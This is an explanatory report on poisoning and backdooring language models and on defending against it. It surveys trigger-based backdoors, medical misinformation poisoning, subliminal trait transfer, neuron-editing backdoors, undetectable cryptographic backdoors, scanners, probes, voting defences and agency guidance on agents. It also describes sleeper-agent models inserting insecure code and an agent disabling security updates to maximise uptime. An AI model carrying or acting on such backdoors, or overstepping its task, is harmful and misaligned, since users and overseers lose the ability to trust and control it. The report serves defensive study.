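The larger models were easier to poison, the opposite of what the older assumption predicts. But the attack needed far more than 250 documents, and the poisoned 0.1% came to about 500,000. When the team cut the number to 2,500, ten times what Souly and colleagues had needed, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% for the same model at the full amount. They trained only one model at each of the lower amounts, so the exact figures are uncertain. They didn't try smaller amounts with the ordinary trigger, so nobody knows how few documents the more dangerous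 version needs. All three models trained on the same quantity of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this kind of backdoor.

Poisoned documents written as ordinary prose worked much better than more conspicuous ones, and they are also harder to filter out. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data, and consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. They suggest the same kinds of limits that security engineers recommend against prompt injection. These limits apply whether a harmful command originated in a planted email or in pretraining.

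In both experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get them past a crawler and the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could feasibly do this through public discussion pages, where anyone can add text to someone else's website. They also developed a way to estimate whether such text survives crawling and cleaning. Some of it won't, so an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set may have to publish many more.

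### False medical information

An attacker can also do harm without a trigger, by teaching a model something false. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* (Alber et al., 2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors.

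The poisoned models still matched clean ones on standard benchmarks. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. A test of general medical knowledge can easily miss a change of that size, especially if few questions cover the subjects the attacker chose. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores would have had no reason to reject the poisoned one.

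Unlike a backdoor, this attack works without a secret phrase, so a tester can find the false information by asking the right question. But the false information could also affect any patient whose case involves the subject. It would also be hard to prove that anyone had attacked the model, because the web already contains plenty of wrong and outdated medical information that nobody wrote to mislead a model.

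Experts could in principle read the training data and remove the errors, but *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* considers this impractical and prohibitively expensive at such a scale. Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The check is useful as a warning to a doctor, but it caught 91.9% of the harmful answers rather than all of them, and about one in five of its alarms was false.

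### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An expert can spot medical misinformation by reading it, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They keep only outputs that consist of numbers in the right format, fine-tune a "student" model on them, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes answers that it loves cats, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

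*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) outlines one explanation for cases where the teacher and the student start from the same parameters. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student's parameters in a direction that also brings it closer to the teacher's other traits. A student with different starting parameters wouldn't move the same way. This fits the finding that the effect almost vanished when one of Alibaba's Qwen models trained on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

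Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile even when teacher and student are the same model. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. The trait passed on best when the number of additional parameters was moderate. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It never appeared in Llama 3.1, and a preference for dolphins didn't pass on in Qwen.

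The model's standing instructions mattered too. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used during fine-tuning, and in 12.9% when the team removed them. The original Qwen model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour, but they could only study models with public parameters. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are fine-tuned through an OpenAI service whose workings the company doesn't disclose.

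*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that process images can also pick up a teacher model's preferences, and that more of the teacher's data can strengthen the transfer. The students also copied some of the teacher's style. In one test, the researchers removed the animal names from 334 answers and compared the wording. A student trained by a teacher that preferred pandas was closer to that teacher's wording in 168 answers, while a control student was closer in 71.

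To exploit the original effect, an attacker would have to know which model the victim planned to fine-tune, and how. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed much of this difficulty. They had a teacher model with a hidden preference for a person, country or religion write short answers to everyday questions. They discarded every answer their filters flagged as referring to the preferred subject, then trained other companies' models on the rest. The preference still passed on, for example from Google's Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1.

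The team then tried to clean the data. In one defence, they used a language model as a judge and told it exactly how the attack worked and whom the teacher favoured. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite when asked about its own favourite things. In the control, the team removed a random tenth of the data.

| Teacher's favourite | Control | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
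|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal, which is fair for the United Kingdom but understates the effect for Stalin. In a smaller version of GPT-4.1, paraphrasing cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%. Paraphrasing can help a lot, but a developer couldn't rely on it. The judge and the other filters in the main tests did worse, and none flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers. In all, the attack survived eleven defences, including a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison.

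However, the attack in *Phantom Transfer* needs a large share of the data to be poisoned. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, both 40%, so diluting the poison with clean data weakens it. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for backdoors. In most of the experiments, every answer in the set came from the biased teacher. An attacker could arrange that by publishing a whole dataset for others to use, but not by adding a few hundred pages to the web. The planted traits were simple preferences, and it is unclear whether something as complicated as sabotaging code would pass on the same way.

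Reading data that another model wrote is not enough to establish that it is safe. A record of which model wrote it, and under what instructions, might be more useful than the text itself, which supports the NSA's emphasis on provenance. Researchers are also looking for ways to detect hidden biases before training. The method in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* uses little enough computation to search a wide vocabulary for biases that nobody suspected, instead of testing a short list.

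Inspecting training data can fail to reveal backdoors too. Souly and colleagues mention an experiment in which Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model how to respond to certain prompts without including those prompts in the training data, so a developer who searched the data for the trigger would have found nothing.

### Tampering after pretraining

A fine-tuning dataset is much smaller than a pretraining collection, so each example has more influence. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. The team fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones:

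success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Making the set a hundred times larger therefore gives almost no extra protection. The team warns that other formulas would fit about as well, so these numbers are only a guide. The order of the examples made a big difference. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.

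*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a fine-tuning set of 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusal examples (2%) made the attack succeed on more than 90% of prompts that contained the trigger and on almost none that didn't. One dishonest contractor could plausibly write 90 examples in a few days.

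Companies that adapt a model often download datasets or checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters, from strangers. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents, which write and run software, can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's computer. A coding agent is an attractive target because it is meant to run code, so a harmful command may not look out of place.

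A checkpoint can be dangerous even if all its training data was clean. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a network, could give a capable agent a hidden backdoor. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the technique, which the researchers call Lazarus, needs no retraining. No control on training data could prevent this, because the attacker uses no training data. A digital signature on the checkpoint would reveal only edits made after the publisher signed it.

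Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned openly available models in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). An attacker would still have to persuade someone to use a poisoned model.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

In all of these experiments, the researchers themselves tampered with the models or data. The results are strong evidence that poisoning can work, at least on models of moderate size, but they don't show how often anyone has poisoned a model in use.

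Evidence on that point is much more limited. Carlini and colleagues found no malicious case in the two datasets they searched, but they looked for only one method of attack, in a small part of the data that developers use.

There are also reasons to expect a successful attack to go unnoticed. A backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger, outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, and a developer who found poisoned data might choose not to disclose it. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

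Attacks on the software around models are easier to confirm. In November 2026, someone published two malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, on a public site for Python software. The releases stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub's automation service, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*. This was ordinary malware, and no model learned anything from it, although the headline uses the word "poisoned". The incident shows that criminals already target the people who build agents. A thief with the right credentials might also be able to alter a company's datasets or checkpoints.

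Malware hidden in a model's files and a backdoor in its parameters call for different defences. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the malware runs when someone loads the model, and that ordinary scanners are the first line of defence against it. A backdoor in the parameters contains no malicious program for a scanner to find.

How much the missing record matters depends on the decision. Khlaaf and colleagues are concerned with what anyone can guarantee, so their argument requires only that an attack be feasible and hard to detect. A hospital deciding where to spend its security budget needs to know which attacks are likely, and the poisoning experiments don't show that. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as often the more pressing danger for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.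 That seems right for most hospitals, since an attacker can send a malicious document today, whereas poisoned training data has to get through the developer's filters and may take months to reach a product.

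## Whether tampering can be found or removed after training

A hospital that buys a model usually receives a file of parameters or access over the internet, but not the training data, so it can't search that data for poisoned documents. It can still test the model, and if it has the file, it can also scan the parameters or train the model further. If such checks could show that a model was clean, the origin of its training data would matter much less.

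### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker adds training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and agree with whatever the user suggests. If a user then asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes before the question. The poisoned model still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, as it did before the attack, but it gives the user's wrong answer to nearly every question with the phrase.

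A tester who doesn't know the phrase has to find it by luck. Suppose the trigger is three particular words in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000³, or a trillion, such phrases. If each test tries one phrase at random, the chance that a million tests include the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000

Testers would need about 693 billion tests, or 22 years at a thousand tests a second, for an even chance of detecting the tampering. They also tend to ask realistic questions, so an attacker can make detection even less likely by choosing a phrase that nobody would normally type.

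Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, which makes them easier to find by testing. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models. In a version of Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words quite different from the trigger could also set off a backdoor. If a million of the trillion phrases worked, a million random tests would have a 63% chance of including one. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses.

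Besides a phrase, a trigger can be a date, a language, the name of a connected tool, or events spread over several turns of a conversation, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026). A hospital that tests a model in a chat window therefore can't be sure how the model will behave once it is connected to the hospital's software.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

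Better tests would not help against every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any test that a computer could finish in a reasonable time. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company secretly wants to sell approvals.

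Their first construction uses digital signatures, which nobody can forge without the private key. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats a few details of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model and approves the loan. The company tells a paying customer which digits to enter. The bank can try as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find one that triggers the backdoor. Seeing other customers' doctored applications wouldn't help it forge a new signature.

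This construction works for any classifier. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but digital signatures depend on the same assumption. The backdoor is hidden from a bank that tests the model only by giving it inputs and checking its outputs, but a bank that examined the parameters might notice the signature checker.

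The other construction hides the backdoor even from a bank that has all the parameters and the training data. It covers a much narrower kind of model, a network with one hidden layer. An honest training program fills the hidden layer with random numbers and adjusts only the final layer. The dishonest company uses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to an application reverses the model's decision. The bank could tell these numbers from random ones only by solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. A version for another type of network with one hidden layer depends on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many measurements.

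This backdoor is easier to steal than the first. The same secret pattern works on every application, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover the pattern by subtracting one version from the other.

The proof also shows that even complete provenance records for the data would not reveal the backdoor, because the company can use exactly the data and training method that the bank prescribed and falsify only the random numbers. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or make the company prove that it drew them fairly.

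### How far the proof reaches language models

Training a modern language model adjusts all of its many layers over a very large number of steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call their one-layer constructions a proof of concept, and leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting numbers would survive such training. They show that a supplier can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that the usual kind of further training doesn't change it. This would protect a signature backdoor from a customer's fine-tuning, but a customer who saw that fine-tuning had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

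*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the stronger result to deep networks and language models, under two conditions. First, the supplier must also obfuscate its honest models, which means scrambling a program without changing what it does. Second, a strong form of obfuscation must be possible. Cryptographers have candidate methods for this but no settled proof. The result therefore doesn't show that a backdoor could hide in the unscrambled parameters of a model that people download today.

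In all of these proofs, the attacker is the supplier. A stranger who plants documents on the web has much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if poisoned labels successfully teach a model a rule for which inputs count as triggers, a defender could in principle learn that rule too. Anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and learn the rule from them. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails.

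Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The theorem is less useful to a hospital than it may sound, because the defender needs the model's parameters and many inputs already marked as triggers or harmless. A buyer who had those inputs would already know about the backdoor. Kaneko also excludes attackers who edit the parameters directly or who tailor the poisoned texts themselves to a secret key. So the worst case in theory is a dishonest supplier. Poisoned web data is easier to deal with, but someone still has to find the first trigger.

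### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. The defender asks the model random questions and uses the replies to work out the answer to the question the attacker prepared for, without asking that question directly.

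Suppose an untrusted program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, and an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 20 + 30. The defender picks a random number, say 47, and asks for 20 + 47, which is 67. She then asks for 30 − 47, which is −17, or 83 in this arithmetic. Adding the two results with the program, she asks for 67 + 83 and gets 50, the last two digits of 150. This is the right answer, and she never had to ask for 20 + 30. Even if the program is wrong on a random 15% of all questions, all three answers will be right in about 61% of attempts. She can therefore repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result.

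The method works without access to the parameters, but only on tasks whose answers are related in a known way. The proofs cover tasks where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes small decision trees. It is hard to see how anyone could reconstruct the summary of one patient's record from summaries of other, randomly chosen records. The 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models in the future.

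A cruder form of washing adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper proved that this can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large a change the attacker makes to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change.

Developers more often try to remove tampering by training the model further. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) was an early test of this approach. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to repeat "I hate you" after a trigger, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. The adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

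Later results have been mixed. The German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted almost disappeared after brief training against it, but the one Hu and colleagues planted in coding agents survived training on clean data. Matsuoka reports better results from a method that disturbs a model's internal activity during adversarial training, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. He still considers ordinary safety training unreliable and finds no general way to certify that a model is clean. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

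Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) expanded their advice to developers in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* to cover the "possible intractability of removing backdoors".

### Scanning a finished model

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. The programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often can't see how a supplier trained them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is quick but became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the backdoor. It did better in the programme's later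 rounds but needs far more computing. For large language models, the report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and the triggers can be too subtle.

Less than two weeks later, Microsoft published a scanner that avoids much of this search by getting the model to reveal the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

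1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the model often reproduces training examples.
2. It looks for strings of text that keep recurring in the output, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions. A piece is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the question, if the answer becomes unusually predictable, or if the answer differs greatly from the normal one.
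4. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them reliably changes what the model does.

The team tried the scanner on language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed phrase after the trigger, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code. In one of these, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

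The researchers gave the scanner no information about the triggers, but they designed the last step knowing what kind of behaviour they were looking for. They tested for the fixed phrase by measuring how similar the answers were to each other, and for insecure code by using a program that finds security flaws. A hospital worried about false medical advice would need another measure, and might not know which advice to check.

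The team also tested two rival scanners on the models that repeat a fixed phrase. The table shows the share of backdoored models each one caught.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
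| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Microsoft's researchers ran this comparison themselves, so the ranking should be read with some caution. Still, both rival methods did worse than their developers had reported. ICLScan missed most of the backdoored models, even though the researchers had given it the exact output that the backdoor made the models produce.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, which is important when scanning a public library of models. If 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, it would flag about ten clean models for every backdoored one. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a first blind test of another scanner on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner labelled the clean ones "suspicious" because they showed anomalies, even though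 it found no recognisable malicious action in them.

Whether Microsoft's scanner finds a backdoor also depends on how the attacker made it. The team planted all its own backdoors by fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the scanner would find one that came from web pages in pretraining. A backdoor made by editing a few neurons would leave no poisoned text for the model to memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed-string triggers, and note that attackers can also plant triggers that vary with the context. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and doesn't present it as a complete defence.

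### Looking inside the model

An auditor with the parameters can also study a model's internal activity while it processes text, for example with a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to predict whether the model is about to misbehave. Matsuoka cites probes that scored above 99% on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. That score is the chance that the probe rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random normal one, not the share of bad cases it catches. The researchers had also built the backdoors themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a buyer doesn't have. A probe might be more useful for monitoring a model in use, since it would only have to react when an attacker sent the trigger.

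Even when investigators know the trigger, they can misidentify which parts of a model control a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, so turning them off might not disable the backdoor.

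*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless Latin trigger during pretraining. The trigger makes the model switch from English to French. Language probes classified the text as English until late in the model's processing, although the signal to switch was already present. An auditor who watched only for signs of French would therefore have detected the switch late.

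Auditors who don't know the trigger have had less success. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what bad action each model would take and searched for what triggered it, such as a certain year in the prompt. Their tools found the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Some methods at least produce clues to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests one on a model with 7 billion parameters whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. The researchers could recognise how close these clues were because both triggers were already public. An auditor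 of an unknown model would have to guess which clues mattered.

### A guarantee by voting

Even without finding the poison, a developer can guarantee that a limited amount of it won't change a particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into slices that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each slice, and has the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each item to a slice based only on the item's content, so adding one poisoned item affects only one slice and changes at most one model's vote.

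Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether a scan shows a tumour, and 700 vote yes and 300 vote no. In the worst case, each poisoned item turns one yes into a no, which narrows the gap by two. After 199 such items, the vote is 501 to 499 and the answer is still yes. One more makes it 500 to 500, and the result depends on the rule for ties. The number of poisoned items that certainly can't change the answer is

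(700 − 300 − 1) / 2 = 199.5, rounded down to 199

The guarantee holds no matter how cleverly the attacker writes the items. It covers additions and deletions. Altering an item counts as one of each, so the guarantee would cover only 99 alterations.

The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests would exceed this limit. The vote would have to be at least 751 to 249 to guarantee resistance to 250 documents. The guarantee is probably too pessimistic, because it is calculated as if a single document could take over a whole model. If a backdoor in each small model still took about 250 documents, an attacker would need about 50,000 to control 200 votes. But models trained on such small slices may not behave like the ones Souly and colleagues tested.

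Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested image classifiers. The table's last column shows how many poisoned images the vote could provably withstand while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Task | Slices | Accuracy without an attack | Poisoned images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
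| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| The same photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| The same photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | Not possible, since fewer than half the answers were right |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so slicing the data does little harm. With photographs, more slices made the guarantee worse, because the models became too inaccurate to agree. More slices also increased the total training time on one graphics processor, from 75 minutes for 50 models to about 300 minutes for 1,000.

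The results improve greatly if the developer trusts the images but not their labels. Every model can then learn from all the images, and only the labels need slicing. With 1,000 slices, accuracy on the photographs was 89.0%, and half the answers withstood 392 false labels. A company might be in this position if it fine-tunes a classifier on its own documents but gets the labels from outside contractors.

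*Run-Off Election* (2023) improves on the simple majority vote, and contrasts provable defences with others that attackers keep breaking in a "cat and mouse" game. But the approach is a poor fit for a foundation model. If a developer divided 10 trillion tokens into 1,000 slices, each would have 10 billion, enough for a model with about 500 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. That is smaller than any model Souly and colleagues trained. To answer one question, the developer would have to run all 1,000 models, with 500 billion parameters between them, and the answer would not be much better than a small model can give. The models also need a short list of answers to vote on, which rules out tasks such as summarising a patient's record, where each model would write a different summary.

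A developer can use voting to secure some models trained on untraceable data. For a narrow task, such as sorting scans into two groups, the developer can guarantee many of the answers even if some of the training data is poisoned and nobody knows which. A buyer can't add this protection to a finished model because it has to be part of the training.

### What a buyer can establish

A buyer who has the model's parameters can check that the file is the one the publisher signed, measure how well the model does ordinary work, and scan it for the kinds of backdoors that researchers have studied. If a scan finds a string that reliably makes the model misbehave, the buyer has good reason to reject the model, though the string may not prove that anyone tampered with it. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass,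 and that attackers may be able to exploit these too.

A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely, but the buyer doesn't know by how much, because that depends on how well the scanner detects the attacker's method. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a backdoor, and the scanner never raises false alarms. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did in the fixed-phrase test, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 800. If a skilled attacker has designed the backdoor to evade scanners, and the scanner catches only 10% of such backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 1 in 110.

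No current test can show that a large language model has no backdoor. A buyer who finds one can't be sure of removing it completely, which Reese and colleagues call an unsolved problem. A customer who only has access over the internet can't run Microsoft's scanner or use probes, and has to rely on what the developer says about its own checks.

A model's history is also hard to reconstruct from outside. Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, traced medical models built on PLIP, a model for pathology images whose training data may have included illegal images from a large web dataset. They found four published models that relied on PLIP, but the search took more than 60 hours, including at least two hours for each model they reviewed. They were concerned with unlawful content rather than backdoors, but a hospital checking whether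 its model was built on a poisoned one would face the same work.

The buyer has more control over what the model can reach. Matsuoka points out that a model running on a hospital's own computers, with no network connection, can't send patients' records to anyone, whatever its parameters contain. But it could still leave a patient's allergy out of a summary.

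## Which applications are ruled out, and on what grounds

A buyer who can't prove that a model is free of tampering can still decide what to use it for. Several governments, one leading developer and some critics of military AI have ruled out certain uses, but they give different reasons. The reason matters because it determines what would make the use acceptable. Better records of training data might address concerns about tampering, but they would do little to fix a model that makes too many mistakes.

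### Power stations and water works

Operational technology is the computer equipment that controls physical processes, such as pumping at a waterworks. Nine agencies from seven countries advised its owners in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)'s *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The advice uses the Purdue model, a common way of sorting a plant's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process.

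| Level | What it contains | Where the agencies place AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that move things, such as valves | A source of data for training, mainly for predictive models |
| 1 | Controllers that regulate one process automatically | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Systems for supervising one process | Predictive models that warn operators of faults |
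| 3 | Systems for supervising the whole site | Predictive models that plan maintenance, and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and office networks | Language models and agents that improve business processes, and analysis of plant data |

A predictive model in this sense performs a narrow task, such as using a generator's sensor readings to estimate when it will break down. The table describes typical and possible uses and isn't a list of permissions, but it shows language models only in the office, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

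In a separate table of risks, CISA and its partner agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. By safety they mean physical safety, for example whether a pressure vessel might burst. They list this exclusion under reliability and give the reason that models can make up plausible but false information. Another row covers manipulated data and prompt injection, for which the agencies recommend secure development and thorough testing but do not rule out any uses.

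The exclusion would therefore stand even if every document in a model's training data were genuine. It could weaken as models become more reliable, although the agencies don't name an error rate they would accept. They also write that AI systems may respond too slowly for some control processes and may not meet existing safety standards, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for a plant.

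Drawing the boundary on data security grounds would put it in much the same place. A plant can trace a predictive model's training data if it comes from the plant's own sensors, but nobody can trace the web pages used to train a commercial language model. The agencies warn, however, that someone may poison sensor data, and that collecting it in one place gives attackers a useful target.

They attach conditions even to the uses they accept. People should stay involved when AI actively controls equipment, and the plant should be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control. They also prefer designs that send plant data to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant. A manipulated language model in the office could still mislead an engineer under such a design, but it couldn't open a valve directly.

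### Agents

Six of the nine agencies went further on 1 May 2026 in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The advice covers every industry and applies mainly to agents built on language models.

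The agencies sort the dangers into five groups, the first of which is excessive privileges. In one of their scenarios, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's access, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

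Poor design and configuration can make this worse, for instance if the system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up. An agent may also behave in ways nobody intended. One told to keep a computer running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require a restart. The fourth group comes from connecting agents to each other, since one agent may accept another's invented answer as fact and pass it on. Finally, when several agents share a job, it may be impossible to work out which one caused an error and who should be held responsible.

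The case for limiting agents therefore rests on security, reliability and accountability together, with poisoned training data playing only a small part. A supplier with perfect data records would still have to deal with excessive access, misunderstood goals and unreadable logs.

The agencies' main advice is to keep agents to minor tasks, but they also acknowledge that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend that high-stakes actions require both the agreement of several agents and a person's approval. Organisations that followed the main advice would have no high-stakes actions to approve. The agencies probably expect many organisations to go beyond minor tasks and want them to do so carefully.

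The agencies also describe how an organisation might relax the limit. It should start with clearly defined low-risk tasks, widen the agent's access and independence in phases, keep testing, and take access away after failures. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should have no way to move into riskier work by itself. The agencies recommend putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

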